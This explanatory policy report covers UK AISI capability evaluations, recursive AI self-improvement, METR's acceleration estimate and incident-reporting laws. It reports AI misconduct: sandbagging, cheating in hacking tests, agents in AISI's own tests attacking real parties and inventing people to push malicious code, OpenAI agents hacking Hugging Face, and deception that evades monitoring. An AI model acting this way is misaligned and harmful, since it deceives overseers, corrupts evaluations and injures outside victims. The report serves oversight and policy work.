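The amount of computing power that AISI allows mattered just as much. To keep results comparable, AISI had capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In mid-2026 it raised the cap to 50 million and published the results in *More compute, more capability*. The length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest task AISI had described in May was 12 hours. With the larger cap, the trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper, which would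 shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months.

The newest results come from simulated networks, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

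AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A year earlier, AISI had reported that models rarely got past the opening stages of a simpler network.

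### Tests that mislead in either direction

Critics can reasonably object that these results come from a cyber range, not a real attack. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to respond to intrusions, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one important Windows defence was disabled for technical reasons, and that a network set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

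Other features of the test made it harder than a real attack might be. No human expert guided the models, and AISI thinks bigger budgets or better supporting software could have improved their results. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The findings are a fair minimum estimate of the models' skill on this network, but not of their success against a staffed one, which the test did not measure. The evaluation gap therefore remains, although AISI said in May that it would add active defences to its simulations.

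The Trends Report also covers only released models. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's directors warned in November 2026 that companies increasingly use their strongest systems internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. AISI can partly address this because companies sometimes let it test a model before release. But a company that disliked the results could withdraw from its voluntary agreement, and the public would see only a chart that no longer included its models.

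Models might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI has confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. To see whether they do it unprompted, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, although a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. This is some reassurance, but only about models that write out their intentions. AISI expects detection to become harder as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

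Cheating causes the opposite error, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut appears more capable than it is. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in 2026 tried it in some hacking tests, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI says its staff read the records by hand before publishing a capability result, and that to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated one. This review is slow, which is a problem because warning indicators need to be timely.

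### Training to the test

Once people know a number matters, they have a reason to improve the number instead of the thing it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law. For example, an AI company might train a model on questions like those on a well-known test, and the model's score would then rise faster than its general ability.

In the Trends Report, open models lagged behind closed ones by four months on a collection of mainstream tests and by eight months on METR's longer tasks. One explanation AISI offers is that developers trailing the leaders tune their models more heavily for the mainstream tests. Another is that open models really are worse at long tasks. If the first is right, the mainstream tests made the gap look half as large as it was.

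Safety indicators create different incentives. A company that wants to release a model quickly would benefit from a low score for dangerous biological skills, and might train the model to refuse or fail the kinds of question it expects from testers. It could also strengthen the safeguards that testers are known to examine and neglect the rest. AISI did find much better protection against biological misuse than in other areas. This also has an innocent explanation, since few ordinary users need the blocked information and companies can block it without annoying many customers.

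AISI limits gaming by keeping its chemistry and biology questions private. It also leaves companies' names off its charts, which removes most of the publicity a high score would bring. Using new tests also limits gaming. Both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy soon after AISI finished it, so OpenAI had no opportunity to train them on it. However, other scientists cannot check whether a secret test measures what AISI thinks it does. A sensible compromise would be to publish old tests when replacing them and let a few outside researchers inspect the current ones.

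### No agreed point for action

The Trends Report gives no score at which the government would act. AISI tests some biological and chemical abilities against thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, but the report does not state how close any model came to them. No public commitment obliged anyone to respond when AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell sharply.

The government's defence is that regulators need to react flexibly, and that AISI passes its findings directly to companies and security agencies without waiting for a fixed trigger. Companies have fixed some weaknesses as a result. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This instruction was clear and useful, but officials decided on it after seeing the result, so nobody outside government could have known beforehand that they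 would issue it, or can tell how they will respond to the next result.

A threshold would also have to specify how to run the test. Suppose ministers had promised emergency measures once models could reliably complete eight-hour hacking tasks. In mid-2026 the best models could do tasks of about two hours with AISI's small computing budget and 14 hours with its large one, so officials could have argued equally well that models were two doublings short of the threshold or had already passed it. A workable threshold would specify the budget, the success rate and the kind of network, such as a simulated utility with a human security team on duty.

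### Measuring the society as well as the model

The same AI model may be far more dangerous in one country than in another, but capability tests don't measure this difference. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed in 2025, addresses this with indicators of how vulnerable a society is to an AI-related risk, how well it could cope with the harm, and how well it could adapt.

For the attack on the power grid, officials could measure vulnerability by the share of control systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. They could measure coping by how long hospitals can run on their own generators and how quickly operators can restore service, and adaptation by how long operators take to repair a newly discovered flaw. The NCSC's advice in December 2026 addresses much the same issues. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*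 reports that the NCSC told organisations to cut unnecessary internet access, take offline any old systems they cannot maintain, practise recovering from attacks, and address flaws within hours instead of days. A count of the organisations that had followed each instruction would be a good indicator.

These measures would change how officials interpret the capability results. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete doubled while the typical repair time fell from ten days to one, the country might be safer than before. If the repair time stayed the same, the country would almost certainly be in more danger. A government can also directly improve its own society's results on these measures, but it cannot easily change what a foreign company's model can do.

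The Trends Report has a few society-wide indicators. AISI studied more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI systems to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly let AI carry out transactions as well as read data. That suggests growing exposure to AI failures, although a listing does not show how many people use a tool. The main drawback of society-wide indicators is that organisations would have to report their own weaknesses honestly. Publishing detailed answers would also give attackers a list of targets, so governments would probably have to release only national or regional totals.

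### When AISI's own tests caused an incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems. AI agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the discovery, but the activity had started three days earlier.

AISI published the details a week later in its *Incident Report*. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer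 refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had given the agents open internet access, turned off their developers' filters against hacking, and not told them to leave real people alone. Some runs also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. That mistake does not explain all the misbehaviour, because agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had what they needed to succeed within the rules. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

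The incident changed the evidence on loss of control. In December 2025, the government's press release had said that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but less than eight months later that was no longer true. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It then based a new test on the incident. According to its list of publications, AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra attempted this sort of attack in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

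The disclosure damages AISI's credibility by revealing a failure, but it also helps, because an institution that publishes its own failure, with counts and causes, is more believable when it reports on other people's. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. That is a poor explanation for AISI's report, which embarrassed AISI itself. GitHub, where much of the activity took place, also confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules.

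However, AISI had drawn too narrow a lesson from a warning in one of its own earlier tests. On 21 July, four days before the agents began, it had published an account of that test, which a mistake had also made impossible to solve. The model had used the open internet to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. AISI secured those systems further but kept running hacking tests with open internet access and no live monitoring. It later conceded that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.

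AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. That review would improve AISI's reputation more than further reports by its own staff, provided METR can publish its conclusions without AISI's approval.

### What the minister told Parliament

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reported on the incidents to Parliament on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He began with AISI's hacking indicator, saying that it was doubling every five months and that newer models were well above that trend. He did not mention AISI's later finding that the trend was even steeper when models had more computing power.

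Narayan listed AISI's incident alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all of them. By that standard, AISI, a government body, fell short of practice that the government recommends to others, although the NCSC published its specific advice on AI agents only in August, after the incident. Narayan also told MPs that the affected organisations had met the cyber security standards in their own countries. If so, complying with ordinary standards will not protect organisations from such incidents, and most of the responsibility falls on whoever runs the agents.

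The statement showed confidence in AISI. Five weeks after AISI's worst public failure, a minister used its figures as the factual basis for policy and assigned it to supply evidence for possible new security rules. The statement also showed that a published indicator can reach Parliament in a form that MPs can question. But Narayan could not settle whether AISI's fixes were adequate, because he represents the government that runs it.

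He cited £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. He did not link the money to any particular test result. He promised that the government would step up its efforts "where required", but did not say what result would require it.

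## The UK warning of November 2026 about AI that builds AI

In November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned the Prime Minister about how much of the work of building their next models AI companies now hand over to AI. AISI's published tests measure what a finished model can do and barely cover this. Both the work and most of the measurement of it happen inside the companies.

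### The letter and its wording

On Saturday 28 November, Andy Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. According to 10 Downing Street, he asked what they were seeing in their own research and how much the pace of progress concerned them. De Zoete and Burnikell's four-page letter is dated the next day. On Monday Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and had it published that afternoon. AISI released a technical primer on the subject the same day.

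The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the conclusion that Burnham read out. The directors judged that AI could outrun human oversight and control "on the current course" and that this might lead to significant harm, but said they were "highly uncertain" about it. They also wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

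In the conclusion, "on the current course" makes the claim conditional on companies and governments changing nothing, and "could" is compatible with almost any probability. One minister could reasonably read it as a 5% chance and another as a 60% chance. A wide range of probabilities would have given Burnham a better basis for deciding how much to spend on precautions, though a single figure would have looked more precise than the evidence allows.

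The directors were firmer about safety, writing that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary, also reports their statement that no known method fully ensures that models act as their developers intend. These statements concern the evidence available now, so a company could refute them by producing better evidence. They also explain why the pace matters so much, since faster progress would be far less dangerous if developers already had methods they knew would work on much stronger systems.

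The letter drew on three years of AISI research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, according to Inc. Russia. The directors thought automation could speed up AI progress considerably as early as 2027, but they did not know when this would happen or how large the effect would be.

### How the process could feed itself

The pathway begins with AI doing more of the research. The AI Security Institute says in its primer that AI agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

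Next, progress quickens. Better AI does more research, and more research produces better AI. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on two things: how much faster each generation of AI makes the research, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. In a simple model,

time for the next generation = time for the last one × (growth in difficulty ÷ growth in research speed)

Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each one makes research 50% faster. The table shows how many months each generation takes if every new improvement requires 20% or 80% more work than the last.

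| Generation | 20% more work each time | 80% more work each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Third | 7.7 | 17.3 |
| Fourth | 6.1 | 20.7 |

AI helps equally in both columns, but four generations take about 35 months in one and 64 in the other. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI makes its research much faster even if its overall progress is slowing down.

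If progress does speed up, testing and oversight may fall behind. The results of a three-month safety evaluation are useful for most of the life of a model that the developer replaces after a year, but if the developer replaces it after three months, they arrive at the same time as its successor. AI can also speed up safety research, so the outcome depends on whether safety or capability research gains more. Capability research may have an advantage because its results are often easier to measure. For example, it is much easier to test whether a program runs faster than to show that a model has no hidden fault.

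This can go wrong without full automation. The directors warned that once AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes to a company's training software in a week, and ten contain serious flaws. Staff who have time to check 200 changes will see about two of the flawed ones. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of the other eight will miss fewer than one on average. But if the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may overlook the same kind of mistake every time, and most of the eight could remain.

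Flaws can then pass from one generation to the next. AISI points out that each generation shapes its successor more as AI systems do more of the work. An AI system might select the training examples, write the program that scores the answers and choose the best version of the new model. If it tends to reward answers that only look right, the new model may learn to produce such answers, and may later reward them in its own successor. This can happen without anyone intending it or any single change looking alarming.

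### What could slow it down

De Zoete and Burnikell listed reasons why the process might stall: a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results without help. O'Shei (2026) develops the point about computing power in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. Engineers with AI tools can write code and prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but they still need computers, electricity and clean data to test their ideas, so more experiments may end up waiting for the same machines.

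A calculation shows how strong this limit could be. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Suppose that were true of 55% of the work, while the other 45%, mostly waiting for experiments, took as long as before. The total time would fall to

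0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

of what it was, so research would be only twice as fast. Even if AI did its 55% instantly, research would be only 2.2 times as fast.

This argument assumes that the slow part stays the same, but AI may also choose better experiments or make programs run more efficiently on existing chips. If it cut the waiting in half, research in the example would become about 3.7 times as fast. A shortage of computers is therefore a good reason to doubt that progress will suddenly become a hundred times faster, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could become three or four times faster. Even the smaller increase would be a serious problem for agencies that take months to design a test.

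Human judgement is a different kind of limit, because a team that runs ten times as many experiments still needs someone to decide which strange results are important. As long as AI does this badly, people will have to do it, which slows the process but gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong. A company racing against rivals has a commercial reason to remove that delay as soon as it can, but doing so would also remove the safeguard.

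Experts disagreed about this well before the letter. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop about how far the automation of AI research could go. It sets out where the participants agreed and disagreed, the assumptions behind their views, and what new evidence could help. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published in September, gives a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement. The most relevant new evidence since then has come from measurements inside the companies.

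### What to measure

AISI's primer also discusses what evidence would help governments and the public follow the process. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed measuring how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents and can intervene in what they do, and how the company divides its computing power. The table connects these and some other possible indicators to the steps of the pathway.

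| Step | Possible indicator | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Share of research tasks that AI leads; how researchers spend their time | Counts easy and important tasks alike |
| Progress quickens | Growth in test scores, including those of unreleased models | Favours tasks with clear right answers |
| Oversight falls behind | Share of agents' actions that people review; share of computing power that goes to safety research | A quick approval still counts as a review |
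| Flaws pass to the next generation | Incidents in which AI systems evade or undermine checks | Successful deception leaves no record |

A government would need to consider several of these indicators together, because a company where AI leads 80% of the research but people reliably catch its mistakes could be safer than one where AI leads 30% and nobody reads the logs. Officials should be most concerned if AI's share of the research rises while human oversight gets worse.

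They also have to distinguish the process they fear from ordinary use of AI tools. Programmers in every industry now use AI, so an indicator that counted any such use would always be raising an alarm. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, addresses this distinction and considers which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

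### Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's agent workdays

The directors cited Anthropic's finding that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. AI contributed substantially to more than 90% of the research, but Anthropic had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

Anthropic estimated the share by having its own models rate the work. AI can classify far more tasks than people could read. But models from the same family may apply the same generous standard for what counts as leading a task, and a newer model may apply the definition differently from an older one. Having people independently rate a sample would show how much these problems affect the estimate.

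The share can also rise without AI taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose researchers complete 100 tasks a month, then give an AI agent 35 small extra tasks that nobody had time for. AI now leads 35 of the 135 tasks, or 26%, but people still lead the same 100. If those 100 include all the important decisions, the agent is useful but the company is hardly closer to recursive self-improvement.

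A fixed list of tasks would reduce this problem. Ho's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research. O*NET is an American government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. If companies reported on the same list every month, with each task weighted by importance, readers could see whether AI was moving from routine coding to choosing what to study.

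The directors' evidence from OpenAI uses a different unit. According to Inc. Russia, the average researcher there directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays each day, up roughly twelvefold from about half a workday at the start of the year. This figure measures how much work the agents do, not how useful it is, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to it as one that makes a discovery in that time. It also depends on what "workday" means. If it means eight hours of an agent's running time, the agent may produce much more or much less than a person would in eight hours. If it means work that would take a person eight hours, the figure depends on somebody's guess.

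OpenAI also compared the cost of using the agents with the researchers' pay. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents would have cost about twice as much in September. This comparison probably overstates the agents' importance, because a company's own costs may be well below its prices and the pay figure excludes shares in the company. If shares made up half of the researchers' total pay, including them would make the two amounts about equal.

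Both companies' figures rose very quickly, and definitions alone are unlikely to explain the rise. The figures are good evidence that AI is doing much more of the work than it did at the start of 2026, but they don't reliably show how much faster the models are improving as a result.

### METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up

METR, the non-profit whose measurements AISI uses to check its own, tried to answer that question directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

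METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. It concludes that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The main calculation compares how quickly Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Anthropic combines its models' results on many tests into one score, using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated the score's growth rate in each period and divided the later rate by the earlier one, which gave 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

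The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the earlier growth rate. For example, if the score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, growth sped up by a factor of 1.9. But if the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 13, the factor is only about 1.5. METR acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable methods.

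METR also repeated the calculation with models from every developer, and the speed-up fell to 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The lower figure is a good reason not to apply the Anthropic estimate to the whole industry.

METR's estimate included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Anthropic had published an earlier estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data as a single jump, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to believe. A government that tested only public models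 could therefore have missed the acceleration.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the rate doubled, and if we read the 80% as a share of the increase, AI added 80% to the old rate and other causes added 20%. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, which would mean that AI added between 24% and 160%. The true range is wider, because the 80% is also a judgement.

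METR gave little weight to the polls in which staff reported a twelvefold gain, because they had answered quickly and because finishing individual tasks faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The interviews suggested a more modest change. Staff said that AI mainly assisted them and seldom made fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

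The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which are also the easiest to train a model on. Abilities such as choosing a promising research question may be improving more slowly, so a doubling on the index could make recursive self-improvement seem closer than it is. A doubling could also understate future progress, because the average for the past year includes months when AI did much less of the research than it does now.

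METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. This contradicts the more confident versions of O'Shei's argument, but METR was not confident in its finding, and its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so readers cannot examine METR's reasoning on the question that forecasts depend on most.

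### Companies as the source of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table describing what it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also called the information commercially sensitive. The safety argument is reasonable, since the details that would let outsiders judge the bottlenecks could also help rivals overcome them. But Anthropic benefits commercially from the secrecy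 and also decides how much is necessary.

An episode from August shows how much latitude this leaves. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI accelerating its research by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the main indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

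METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public statement may have been true, but it did not show how close the decision was. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so readers learn almost nothing from a plain yes or no.

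A better rule would specify in advance how to handle the uncertainty. For example, a company could treat the threshold as crossed once there was a 25% chance that the true value exceeded it. This would cause more false alarms, but an early warning threshold is meant to give people time to act, which they lose if the company waits until it is sure.

Companies have interests in bending the figures in different directions. Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR visited, and investors may like evidence of rapid progress. But crossing a safety threshold can bring extra work and unwelcome attention.

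Two papers from that autumn addressed the lack of independent information. A Cambridge paper in September called for governments to make companies report indicators of research automation. In October, RAND found that no systematic reporting of this kind existed. A government therefore cannot yet compare Anthropic's 26% with OpenAI's six workdays to tell which company is further along in automating research. Some laws already require companies to report serious incidents, but research automation can advance a long way without causing one.

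Compulsory reporting would make the numbers regular and comparable, but not necessarily correct, because the companies would still produce them. Officials would also need the right to inspect the underlying records, perhaps through AISI or an evaluator such as METR, which would have confidential access and be free to publish its conclusions. The public would then have to trust the inspector instead of companies reporting on themselves.

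### A warning that may come late

The directors told Burnham that clear signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun. Delay is part of the problem, because the 26% figure describes August and was three months old when the letter reached Burnham.

The indicator may also move very fast once it starts. A share cannot grow beyond 100%, so analysts often describe the spread of a new technology with an S-shaped curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then slow again. A standard S-shaped curve through Anthropic's two figures, taking the February share as 1%, reaches 50% in October 2026 and about 92% in February 2027. Two points are far too few for a forecast, and METR's finding that AI still mainly assisted people in October suggests that the change was slower than this, or that "leading" a task requires less independence than it sounds. But the example shows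 why annual reports would be almost useless for this pathway, since on this curve the share rises from about 1% to above 90% between one February and the next.

Officials who wanted more lead time would have to watch for earlier steps and act on weaker evidence. For instance, they could require a company to show that its checks were working once AI led 20% of its research, long before anyone could demonstrate that AI was developing its own successors. Some of these early warnings would be false alarms, but the checks would also catch ordinary faults in the company's software.

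According to UA.News, the directors added that several authorities and AI companies had warned that the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) had reported a similar appeal in September from leading AI scientists and executives, who said the world was not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion".

### What the government announced

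Burnham set up the new Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
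- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third principles respond directly to the dependence on company data. None of the four includes an indicator or a threshold, so their effect will depend largely on the details. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards, which would be voluntary, before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Its directors had told Burnham to expect drafts within weeks on how to monitor frontier models, make automated research more transparent and manage risk.

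The letter is unlikely to have caused all these plans. A government would have difficulty designing a Cabinet committee and a G20 programme in a day, and the letter mentioned the coming standards. Burnham had also discussed the subject with AISI in the preceding days. He probably used the letter to explain decisions that he and his officials had already prepared. The public assessment was still useful, because MPs could question him about the reasoning as well as the policy. The letter is even less likely to have led to the £500 million that Downing Street listed for AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services, since the Budget had already provided that money.

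The timing of the compact is awkward because the Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost exactly a year after the letter, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If Anthropic keeps up the pace METR estimated, it will make progress before the leaders meet that would have taken two years at the old rate. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait that long, and said international work should start immediately.

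Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactic, shared his concern but wanted firmer measures. He told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, because AI companies were unlikely to open themselves to inspection voluntarily. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected many hacking incidents in 2027, some of them extremely severe.

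When Amodei called earlier in the autumn for AI companies to slow down together, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. O'Shei's objection is more specific, and those who wrote the compact could act on it. He accepts that AI tools are helping Anthropic's teams but regards it as a separate claim that recursive self-improvement would face no serious obstacles. A doubling on a company's own index does not establish that claim. Burnham did not try to settle the dispute. He told MPs that the outlook was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, but that countries needed to discuss safeguards now.

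## Laws that require reporting and publication: California, New York and the European Union

The standards that AISI is drafting for the G20 will be voluntary, but California and the European Union already require companies by law to report on their most capable models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In all three places, the agency that receives the reports learns far more than the public does.

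### Why governments need a right to information

Only the developer has the logs of what its unreleased models do, so a government without legal powers learns only what the company decides to tell it. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control but told his investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. But if the numbers are right, OpenAI's public disclosures left out about two-thirds of the incidents.

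NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta also accused OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Voluntary disclosure does make such comparisons unfair to candid companies, because one that reports all 40 of its incidents looks worse than one that reports 27 of its 80.

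Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) reported that OpenAI had formal plans for responding to AI safety incidents, but found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents. A law can require every company to answer the same questions by the same deadline, and can penalize false answers.

### What California's developers publish and what they send in confidence

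California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as generating evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

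The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, and it already invites comments on them on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* web page.

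A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests its models, protects unreleased ones from theft and manages the risks of using them internally. The law sets no standard for the framework's contents. According to the California State Assembly analysis, developers simply have to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. This gives them a reason to be vague, since a company faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it breaks a promise to stop at a precise test score but risks very little by promising to "consider appropriate measures."

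When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It need not publish this summary while only its own researchers use the model.

A large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Only officials who need the information may see it, and the public cannot obtain it under the state's public records law. SB 53 expressly allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but does not expressly allow it to share these summaries. Legislators may therefore never see the summaries, which cover the kind of internal use that worried AISI's directors.

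### Which incidents count

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report four kinds of *critical safety incident* to Cal OES:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
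- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

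Only the category for deception can give warning before anyone is harmed. This limitation became a problem within the law's first year. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI's agents had taken about 17,600 recorded actions over several days, but nobody had been killed or injured. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published the article, adds that SB 53 also did not cover the later disclosures about Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

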